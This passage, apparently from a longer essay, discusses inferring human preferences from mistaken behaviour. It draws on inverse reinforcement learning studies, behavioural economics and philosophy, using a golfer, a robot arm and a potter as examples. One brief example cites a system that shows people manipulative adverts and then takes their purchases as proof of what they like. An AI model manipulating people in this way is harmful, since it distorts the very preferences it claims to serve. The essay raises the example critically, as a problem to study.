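Armstrong and Mindermann say the theorem applies to human observers too, even though people routinely judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree. Because behaviour alone doesn't settle the matter, they argue, people who reach the same conclusions must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and say that people can't have learned them from observation.

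I think this reply is right, but agreement alone doesn't show that the shared assumptions are true. They may well be fairly good, because human observers resemble the people they watch. But observers make systematic errors when they differ from those people. For example, someone who finds a task easy may struggle to believe that another person can't do it.

Even with unlimited data on behaviour, a machine can't learn the assumptions it needs to separate preference from skill. Paul Christiano argued this in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Suppose we had a complete record of what a person would do in every situation, and unlimited computing power. We could then predict everything she would do, including her mistakes, without knowing which actions were mistakes. We would need to know that to help her do better than she does.

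### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a machine can infer with weak assumptions. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. We assume he underestimated the work and wanted to finish on time. A model that allows people only random errors can't distinguish him from a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

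Their programs learn the planner with a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of a planning calculation. All of the programs rely on the assumption that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That assumption isn't enough, because a perverse planner could also be consistent across tasks, so the researchers tried two further assumptions separately.

In the first version, the program is given the person's rewards for some of the tasks. It trains the network to predict the person's behaviour in those tasks from the rewards. Then it keeps the network fixed and searches for the rewards that would explain their behaviour in the other tasks. The second version is given no rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate perfect agents in simulated tasks, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

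Shah and colleagues tested 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Six kinds always took the action they judged best. Of these, one was optimal, two discounted the future as Alice did on her way to lunch, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it and one was underconfident. The other six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise. Each program received 8,000 policies, and the version with known rewards got the rewards for 7,000 of them. The researchers then computed the best plan for each inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward it earned. The table averages the results within each group of six.

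| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 75% | 85% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned planner, started near optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Learned planner, no starting point | 3% | 3% |
| Near-optimal choice, exact planning | 96% | 48% |

The learned planners did well in both groups, while each fixed assumption either failed badly in at least one group or fell behind. Without the near-optimal starting point, though, learning recovered almost none of the reward. Yet the program that learned without that starting point was the best at predicting actions. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. The exact planner predicted only 26%,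 although it had recovered 98% of the reward from that demonstrator. Several actions are often equally good, which lowers all three prediction rates. These results clearly illustrate Christiano's point that predicting someone is different from knowing what she wants.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning demonstrators' biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. Their results support this for demonstrators without noise, but with noise the exact planner did far worse than the learned ones, presumably because it assumed almost no random mistakes.

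The overconfident demonstrator most resembles our golfer, and learning the demonstrator's planner helped least in that case. Without noise, assuming optimal choice recovered 87.5% of the reward, compared with 82.1% for the planner learned from known rewards and 86.7% for the one that started near optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works as long as a demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, because the program can then identify that square. Our golfer usually ends up in the water, so the maze results don't show what preferences a program with a learned planner would infer for her.

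Both versions also rely on assumptions that can't be checked from behaviour alone. Known rewards have to come from somebody who already knows what the person wants. To apply what it learns to other tasks, the program must assume that the person makes the same kinds of mistakes in them. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different shortcuts for different tasks. For example, a golfer may judge her shots realistically in a competition but too optimistically in a casual round.

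### The same problem in economics

Economists met this difficulty when they began to infer preferences from choices over time. To predict the effects of changes with almost no precedent, such as a cut in Denmark's tax on new cars, they need to know people's preferences, not just their habits. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour doesn't determine those preferences. With ten situations and three possible actions in each, a policy has 20 free numbers, since the probabilities in each situation must add up to one. The rewards have 30, and the person's beliefs about what follows each action have 270.

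Where behaviour alone is not enough, economists usually add assumptions. They suppose that people's beliefs match the true odds, that the observer knows how much people discount the future, and that the reward for one "anchor" action is already known in every situation. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed anchor reward is wrong, the model may still fit the data perfectly while giving the wrong rewards and predictions.

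For example, if the golfer knows her odds, has a β of 5, and chooses to hit over the pond nine times in ten at the first hole, then that shot is worth 0.44 more to her than going around. An economist who fixes the fairway at 0.4 and the pond at 0 infers that the green is worth 4.2, and predicts that she will tap her ball into the pond 12% of the time at the second hole. Another economist, who fixes both at 0, explains the first hole equally well but infers 2.2 for the green and predicts 50%.

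Rawat and Rust also describe a reward that always fits. Give each action the logarithm of how often the person chooses it:

reward = log(probability of the action).

For the golfer, this gives −0.1 for hitting over and −2.3 for going around. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula then predicts that she hits over on nine shots in ten, the same frequency the values came from. This is the economists' version of the agent who wants to do exactly what she does.

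Changing the environment helps, as it did at the second hole. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, from behaviour in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. The proof assumes that the form of the planner is known, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. Rawat and Rust also report that some predictions are the same under every reward that fits the behaviour, so an observer who can't identify the preferences may still be able to answer a particular question about them.

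If beliefs are the source of the trouble, we can try to measure them. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin showed how choices can reveal mistakes once the observer knows a person's beliefs or can restrict them. For instance, we could let the golfer choose between winning $10 if her next shot over the pond reaches the green and winning $10 if a spinner lands on red. We vary the size of the red part until she doesn't care which she takes. If that happens when the spinner is 80% red, she believes that she clears the pond four times in five, and her record shows that she is wrong. The golfer who wants the pond and knows her odds would switch at 20%. The bet works if she wants the money and isn't backing herself out of pride, which are again assumptions about what she wants and how she chooses.

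### Retries, corrections and speech

An observer who assumes that a golfer is roughly rational can learn more about what she is trying to do by asking her, because speech and other signals depend on different skills from her shots. But her answer is also behaviour, so it can't replace that assumption. A golfer with the opposite preferences who consistently acted against them would give the same answer and play the same shots.

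Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose that a robot can interpret all such signals in the same way, as choices. For each one, the robot needs to know what else the person could have done, and what each option would mean for the robot's own behaviour. It then applies the Boltzmann formula:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward of the robot behaviour that the choice stands for).

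The robot combines several signals by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each type of signal. The first three columns of the table below follow Jeon and colleagues. The last column gives an example of a failure that the robot would misinterpret if it used a single β for every type.

| Signal | What the person could have done | What the choice stands for | What might go wrong |
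|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Made any movement | That movement | She couldn't make the better ones |
| Push on the robot's arm | Pushed any distance in any direction | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit | She wasn't strong enough to push it further |
| Off switch | Pressed it or done nothing | Stopping here, or carrying on | She didn't see the danger in time |
| Instruction | Said anything the robot understands | Any path that fits the words | She didn't think of the right words |
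| Praise or blame | Given either | The robot's path, or the one she expected | She expected too much |

A low β represents inconsistency, but most of the failures in the last column go in one direction. If a weak patient moves a robot's arm 5 centimetres because she can't manage 20, a robot that assumes she could have pushed it anywhere will infer that 5 was enough. If a person reacts too slowly to reach the off switch, it will infer that she approved. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot can get the set of options wrong when nobody has stated it, and that learning from a person may do more harm than good if the robot's model of her is wrong.

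If an observer has a bad error model for one signal, adding a second signal may not correct the mistake. Suppose the golfer says that she is trying to reach the green, and that people are wrong or joking about such things one time in a hundred. Her statement alone favours the green by 99 to 1. But an observer who assumes that she knows her odds has already concluded from ten rounds that she wants the pond, by about 7,000 to 1. Multiplying the two still leaves this observer favouring the pond by about 70 to 1, and the observer must suppose that she is joking. For an observer who allows for her false belief, her shots favour neither of the two golfers who were tied, so her statement is enough to decide between them.

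The multiplication also assumes that the signals are independent once we know what she wants. A false belief breaks this assumption, because a golfer who overrates herself will hit over the pond, bet on herself and tell everyone she usually clears it. If the observer counts these as three separate pieces of evidence, it will be too sure of its conclusion.

Retries are weaker evidence than one might expect. Suppose the golfer's ball has gone into the pond and her partner offers her another shot, with only the last ball counting. If she wants the green and overrates her shots, she accepts 98% of the time. If she wants the pond and knows her odds, she still accepts 27% of the time, because another shot would probably land in the water too. Her acceptance therefore favours the first explanation by only 3.7 to 1, much less than a refusal to tap the ball into the pond would. Retries are most informative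 when a person who wanted the first result would lose something by trying again.

Instructions need interpretation too. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by not moving at all. It should consider what else the person might have said, and infer that someone who wanted it to stay still would have told it to. They also suggest that a robot can learn from the type of signal a person picks, since someone who switches it off has decided against correcting it. This seems sensible if the person could have done either, but if they can reach the switch and can't move the robot's arm, the choice reveals nothing about which they would have preferred.

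The state of a room can also be evidence of what people want. For Jeon and colleagues, shoes lined up by the door suggest that somebody wanted them there. A robot using the same reasoning would take a crooked shelf as evidence that somebody wanted it crooked, unless it also had some idea of how well the household puts up shelves.

An observer who deliberately changes a person's circumstances also risks changing the person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. The second hole is a fair test because it only gives the golfer a different shot to play, whereas a caddie who talked her into one of the shots would learn less from her choice.

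### Adding words to demonstrations

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) used large language models to combine instructions with demonstrations. They taught a robot arm at MIT to carry a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. A demonstration in which the mug swings wide of the laptop might mean that the laptop matters, that the person matters, or that the demonstrator prefers curved paths. An instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" narrows down the possibilities.

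The robot's situation is described by 19 numbers, which give the positions and angles of the arm and the things around it. A language model reads the instruction and marks which numbers are relevant. During training, the program randomly changes the irrelevant ones and penalizes the reward function if the function's output changes. The language model sometimes marks the wrong numbers, and those mistakes do less harm this way than if the program deleted the numbers considered irrelevant.

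People also give incomplete instructions. If someone says only "Stay away", a second language model compares her demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points to infer what she was avoiding. Across six simulated preferences, the instructions it suggested included the right one 76% of the time.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated preferences to seek, avoid or ignore each of five features. It needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier method that used the instruction only as an extra input. Two experts also guided a real robot arm by hand to record 1,200 demonstrations. When the robot chose among recorded paths for preferences it hadn't trained on, the new method's average regret was 45% lower than the earlier method's, and 59% lower when the researchers supplied the correct marks.

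The robot learns from the instruction what matters to the person, but not how well she can demonstrate it. Masked IRL still relies on the Boltzmann model for that. The experts were presumably good at guiding the arm, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for someone who isn't. Its way of clarifying instructions could even make things worse for her. Suppose she wants the mug kept away from the laptop, but the arm is heavy and sags towards the laptop, and she says only "Laptop". The language model would correctly mark the laptop as relevant. It would then compare her path with the shortest one and, because hers passes closer to the laptop, might well interpret her instruction as "Stay close to the laptop". Hwang and colleagues suggest that people could help to refine the marks, but the marks are already right in this case, so she would have to tell the robot that the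 arm had gone the wrong way.

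## Is there always a preference behind a mistake?

The woman with the mug could tell the robot that its arm had gone the wrong way because she had something definite in mind. The methods described so far assume that everyone has a preference of this kind, which the person's limits then distort. Even Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that such a preference exists. Economists and philosophers have argued about this for decades, and some think that people sometimes have no such preference.

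### Preference as choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice and to stop referring to mental states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Saying that a shopper prefers tea to coffee then just means that she takes tea when she could have had coffee. The definition still requires her to be consistent, so if she takes tea when coffee is available, she mustn't take coffee on another day when tea is available. Most economists never went as far as Samuelson, and he may have changed his mind.

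On this definition, nobody can want something and miss it through lack of skill. Our golfer chooses a shot, not where the ball lands. Hitting over the pond reveals that she prefers this shot to the safe one. It doesn't reveal that she prefers the green to the water, because nobody offered her that choice. An economist could describe the shot as a one-in-five chance of reaching the green, but he would then have to know that she believes those odds, and beliefs are mental states too.

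Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gives an example of how a person's false belief can mislead an observer about her preferences. Norma can have a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, and she takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. An observer who knows only what was in the boxes will conclude that she prefers pears to apples.

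Amartya Sen objected that people's choices can differ from their preferences even when they make no mistake. Hausman (2012) reports that Sen distinguished two meanings of preference: a ranking of options by how much the person expects to benefit, and a ranking that represents her choices. The two agree only if people always choose what benefits them most. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen points out that people also act from commitment, doing what they think is right even when it makes them worse off. In a later example, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple when there are two. By Samuelson's standard she is inconsistent, since she chose nothing over the apple and then the apple over nothing. An observer who assumes that she cares only about the fruit would have to call one of these choices a mistake, although she intended both.

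### Is there a rational agent inside?

If preferences lie behind choices, an economist needs a way to find them when choices conflict, as they often do. In one well-known experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. In another, workers choosing a snack for the following week picked unhealthy ones more often late in the afternoon, when most of them were probably hungry. Behavioural welfare economists treat many such conflicts as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without the mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this project "preference purification", a name they take from Hausman, who defends it. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they argue that it rests on a false picture of people.

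They criticize one method that closely resembles inverse reinforcement learning. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave conflicting answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. The doctor fits a model in which the patient distorts probabilities and gives extra weight to losses. She then removes both distortions from the model and chooses the treatment it now ranks highest. An observer does the same thing when they infer a planner and a reward together, and then plan for the reward without the planner's faults.

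But it isn't always clear that the patient has made an error. Infante and colleagues discuss a pair of choices known as the Allais paradox. The first choice is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the chance of the larger prize in the second. This combination violates expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, because the second pair is the first pair with an 89% chance of $500,000 removed from each side. The doctor's model explains the choices by supposing that people give more weight to the step from 99% to 100% than to the step from 10% to 11%. That may describe their choices well, but they don't hold a false belief about the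 chances. The experimenter has just told them the chances, and they could repeat them correctly.

Infante and colleagues say that such a person behaves only *as if* she held a false belief. Likewise, the lunar lander players may only have played as if they believed the craft fell slowly. The golfer is a better case for the purifiers, because her bets could show that she really expects to clear the pond.

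The purifiers also need perfect reasoning to produce a definite preference. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging, describe bad decisions as those people wouldn't make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine someone who has all of these, and call him SuperReasoner. He is otherwise exactly like Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If those facts don't settle which is better for him, he still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front. He breaks no rule of reasoning by following it, and if he does, his choices depend on the layout of the counter just as Joe's do.

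Infante and colleagues argue that insisting on a fixed underlying preference means picturing a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no evidence for such an agent. Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one, but this division doesn't show that the slow system could produce complete and consistent preferences by itself.

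Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sell the same product at different prices, and customers facing complicated tariffs often fail to pick the cheapest. This is an error because everyone prefers to pay less for the same thing, so the prices rank the tariffs whatever the customer thinks of them. The rules of chess and the points in a golf competition also provide a ranking that doesn't depend on the player's opinion, which helps to explain why researchers find skill easiest to study in games. There is no such independent ranking for a choice between a mug and $5.

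#### Replies to the objection

Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify Joe's real preference without imagining an agent inside him. His version of Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, so Hausman concludes that he would rather have the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe does regret the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had come to the cafeteria hungry, with too little money for the cake, he might equally have regretted having to eat the fruit. If we asked Joe which regret reflects his true self, his answer might depend on where he was at the time. This is a good reply about Hausman's Joe, but Hausman's evidence would be much stronger for a man whose regrets all favoured the same choice. Infante and colleagues claim only that there is no general reason to expect a fixed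 preference.

Bernheim defends behavioural welfare economics without assuming that people have "true preferences". He thinks it likely that we combine the many sides of an experience into one judgement only when we have to choose or answer a question. He also considers the usual definitions circular, because they identify mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, and true preferences from choices that aren't mistakes. Bernheim therefore counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood what it would lead to. Norma was wrong about the box but not about how much she likes pears. When the remaining choices conflict, he ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when she could have the first. If the price she would accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how she is asked, he concludes that owning it is worth between $3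 and $5 to her and doesn't narrow the range further.

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) grants the purifiers' premise that people ought to have consistent preferences, but argues that their conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose someone is choosing between a small flat near her work and a large one near the woods. Perhaps she ought to decide how much commuting she would accept for more space. But the theory of rational choice and her own desires may both leave that open, and until she decides, there is no fact about which flat she really prefers. More data about her would not help, because she hasn't decided.

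Suppose the fairway is worth 0.4 to the golfer and the pond 0, but she has never settled whether the green is worth 1 or 3. With a one-in-five chance of success, hitting over the pond is worth 0.2 if the green is worth 1, and 0.6 if it is worth 3. She should go around to the fairway if the green is worth less than 2, and over the pond if it is worth more. She wanted the green and missed it, but because she never settled its value, there is no answer to whether she chose the wrong shot.

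Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest way to use purified preferences. An economist who models where unemployed people live may have to give a single address to someone with two homes. The single address makes the model workable, but the economist doesn't claim to have discovered where the person really lives. An inferred reward function could be useful in the same way, as long as nobody mistakes it for something the demonstrator had in mind.

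### Finding people rational

Interpretationists think that wanting something consists in behaving in a way that, as a whole, makes the most sense if we take the person to want it. On this view, a preference need not be a separate item in her head that an observer might fail to find, so the search for a hidden preference starts from the wrong idea of what a preference is.

Donald Davidson asked how we could understand someone when we know neither their language nor their beliefs. In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a handsome yawl. He may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, it's more likely that he uses the word "yawl" differently from you. We can't settle what he means without deciding what he believes, or the reverse, so we have to choose the combination of meanings and beliefs that makes him most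 reasonable overall. Davidson calls this the principle of charity. He thinks interpretation requires it, because a creature we couldn't find largely rational would have no beliefs or desires to interpret.

The principle of charity limits how much failure we can attribute to anyone. If your companion calls every ketch a yawl, you conclude that he uses the word differently, not that he keeps mistaking one boat for the other. But charity applies to the whole person, so it doesn't require us to say that a golfer who hits into the pond every week wants to. She also pays for lessons and taps her ball away from the water at the second hole, which would be foolish if she wanted it in the pond. If she wants to reach the green, we have to attribute only one false belief to her, about her long shots. A lasting failure can therefore count as a failure as long as most of what the person otherwise does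 and believes makes sense.

Davidson's view also gives a principled reason to reject the perverse golfer, who always acted against her own preferences and whom no behaviour could rule out. He would say she is an ordinary golfer whom someone has described badly, because a person can't have desires that everything she does defeats. This reason depends on accepting his account of desire. Someone who thinks desires are brain states with particular causes can still ask which state is producing her behaviour. People do seem to judge one another charitably, as the experiments with children suggest, but evidence about how observers judge doesn't establish Davidson's claim about what it takes to have a desire.

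Daniel Dennett puts more weight on prediction. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes a strategy in which we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict its behaviour from that. On his view, if the strategy reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, it really has those beliefs and desires. When the strategy fails, we can look at how the thing is built instead. For example, we predict that a weak chess player will defend his queen because he wants to win. If he repeatedly loses it to knights, we say that he tends to overlook them. We still attribute the desire to win to him because it predicts nearly everything else he does at the board.

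Dennett holds that if two interpretations predicted everything equally well, there would be no deeper fact about which was right. On this view, if a golfer's whole life consisted of playing the first hole, the claim that she wanted the green and overrated her shots would be no truer than the claim that she wanted the pond and knew her odds. Real golfers also do things off the course, and that behavior usually favors one interpretation over the other.

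However, the best interpretation also has to be right about what a person would do in situations that never came up. On a crude version of Dennett's view, Steinhardt and Evans's man with the boring job would like boring work, because assuming so predicts what he does on nearly all his days. But if somebody gave him on the first day what he was working towards, he would stop going to work, and the model would wrongly predict that he'd keep going. An observer usually has no data about such situations.

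### When is a habit an error?

If what a person wants depends on what she would do, another difficulty is that people make mistakes. Saul Kripke raised this difficulty about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that what someone means by "plus" depends on the answers she is disposed to give. Then a person who regularly forgets to carry, and so says that 18 plus 34 is 42, doesn't mean addition. She means some odd operation that turns 18 and 34 into 42, so her answer isn't a mistake.

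The problem also applies to wanting. The helicopter pilot who misjudged height would fly his loops 3 metres too low every time. If his dispositions alone determine what he wants, he wants low loops and flies them well. We can't avoid this by asking what he would do if he made no errors, because we would already need to know which loops were errors. Bernheim found the same circularity in economics. The impossibility theorem limits what an observer could find out about the pilot, but Kripke's question is harder because it concerns what fact about the pilot makes 30 metres right and 27 wrong.

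Simon Blackburn defends dispositions in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984) by pointing out that people are disposed to check, take back and replace their answers as well as to give them. The woman who says 42 would withdraw it if she counted out 18 coins and then 34 more. The pilot would climb if he saw his height on an altimeter. We can then call a performance an error if the person's own further dispositions would lead her to correct it. Lee Sedol's losing move counts as an error on this account if he would have taken it back after seeing the refutation.

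Kripke had already considered corrections and doubted that they would be enough, because some people stick to a wrong answer whatever anyone shows them, and others let a confident friend talk them out of a right one. If we count only the good corrections, the account becomes circular again. Blackburn's answer works best for people whose corrections settle on one choice, as the pilot's would. Joe's don't, because he corrects his choice of cake when he is in front of the mirror and his choice of fruit when he is in the cafeteria. But if nothing he could learn or reconsider would ever settle the matter, it is hard to see what we would miss by saying that he has no fixed preference between cake and fruit.

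### Three hard cases

The views differ most on people who fail at something they didn't want in the ordinary way. The table shows what each view implies about the statement "she wanted it and lacked the skill".

| Case | Choice alone | What she would choose without her limits | Best interpretation of her as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A climber who cares more about the attempt than the summit | Undetermined | False | True of her aim on the rock, false of what she wanted from the day |
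| A violinist who stops wanting the job she can't get | False once she stops applying | Undetermined | True last year, false now |
| A beginner who wants to make "a nice bowl" | Undetermined | Undetermined | True of a nice bowl, undetermined for any exact one |

A climber drives past a cable car to reach a difficult route, and falls just below the top. Her choices show that she prefers climbing to riding, but she never had a choice between finishing the route and falling. Suppose the attempt is worth 10 to her and reaching the summit by climbing adds 2. By falling, she loses 2 of a possible 12. An observer who assumes that only the summit matters will think she lost everything, and may try to help by offering her a ride in the cable car.

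Asking what the climber would do with perfect skill doesn't help. If she couldn't fall, she would find this route dull and drive on to a harder one, so removing her limits also removes the desire we were asking about. Interpreting what she actually does works better. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games* (2020), describes players who take up a goal for the sake of the struggle to reach it. The climber has to want to reach the top while she is on the rock. Otherwise there would be no struggle, and we couldn't explain why she reaches for one hold and not another. So she wanted to reach the top and lacked the skill, but this tells us little about how her day went.

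The violinist fails three auditions for an orchestra and stops applying. A year later, she says that she never really liked orchestral playing. Jon Elster examined such changes in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster uses the term "adaptive preference formation" for cases where people's desires shrink to fit what they can get, without their choosing or noticing it. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from changing one's beliefs about a thing while still wanting the qualities it was thought to have. By this distinction, the fox has only changed his belief about the grapes, since he would presumably still like sweet ones.

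Her silence could have several explanations. She may still want the job but think another audition hopeless, she may have persuaded herself that orchestras are badly run, or she may no longer want the job at all. Someone who looks only at her choices can't distinguish these, because in each case she stays at home. If the orchestra offered her a place and she refused, that would suggest she no longer wanted it, unless she refused out of pride. An acceptance would be harder to interpret, because she may have wanted the place all along or started wanting it again once it was available. Elster treats that kind of reversal as a sign that a preference was adaptive rather than learned from experience.

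On Davidson's view and Dennett's, the violinist wanted the job last year but couldn't play well enough to get it, and what she wants now is a separate question. Someone trying to purify her preferences has to decide whether losing the desire was itself an error. Her real preference is still for the orchestra if it was, but not if she was sensibly accepting the limits of her ability. Neither full information about orchestras nor better reasoning will settle this.

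A beginner sits down at a potter's wheel for the first time, wanting to make a nice bowl. Her first attempt collapses. The result is clearly not a nice bowl, so she wanted one and lacked the skill to make it. Her tenth attempt stands up, but it is rather thick and leans to one side. "Nice" is vague in the way that Thoma says "tasteful" is. It has borderline cases, and a small enough change never seems to turn a nice bowl into one that isn't. The beginner had no particular width or thickness in mind, so her tenth bowl was not a failed attempt at an exact bowl she intended.

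A method that looks for a preference behind a mistake will find one even if there was none. If we treated her ten bowls as noisy copies of a single intended shape, as the helicopter researchers treated the pilot's flights, the program would return a precise shape that she had never thought of. Bernheim's partial ranking suits her better, since it can rank every bowl that stayed up above every bowl that collapsed and leave many other pairs unranked.

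Her teacher might put two bowls in front of her and ask which is more like what she was trying to make. She points to the thinner one, and from then on she may be trying to make thin bowls and failing. But her answer doesn't show that she wanted a thin one all along, because she may have formed the preference when she saw the choice. Beginners often learn what to aim for while they learn how to do it. An observer who compares her early and late bowls and assumes that only her skill has changed will conclude that she had the new aim from the first day, and will count some of what she did before she had it as clumsiness.
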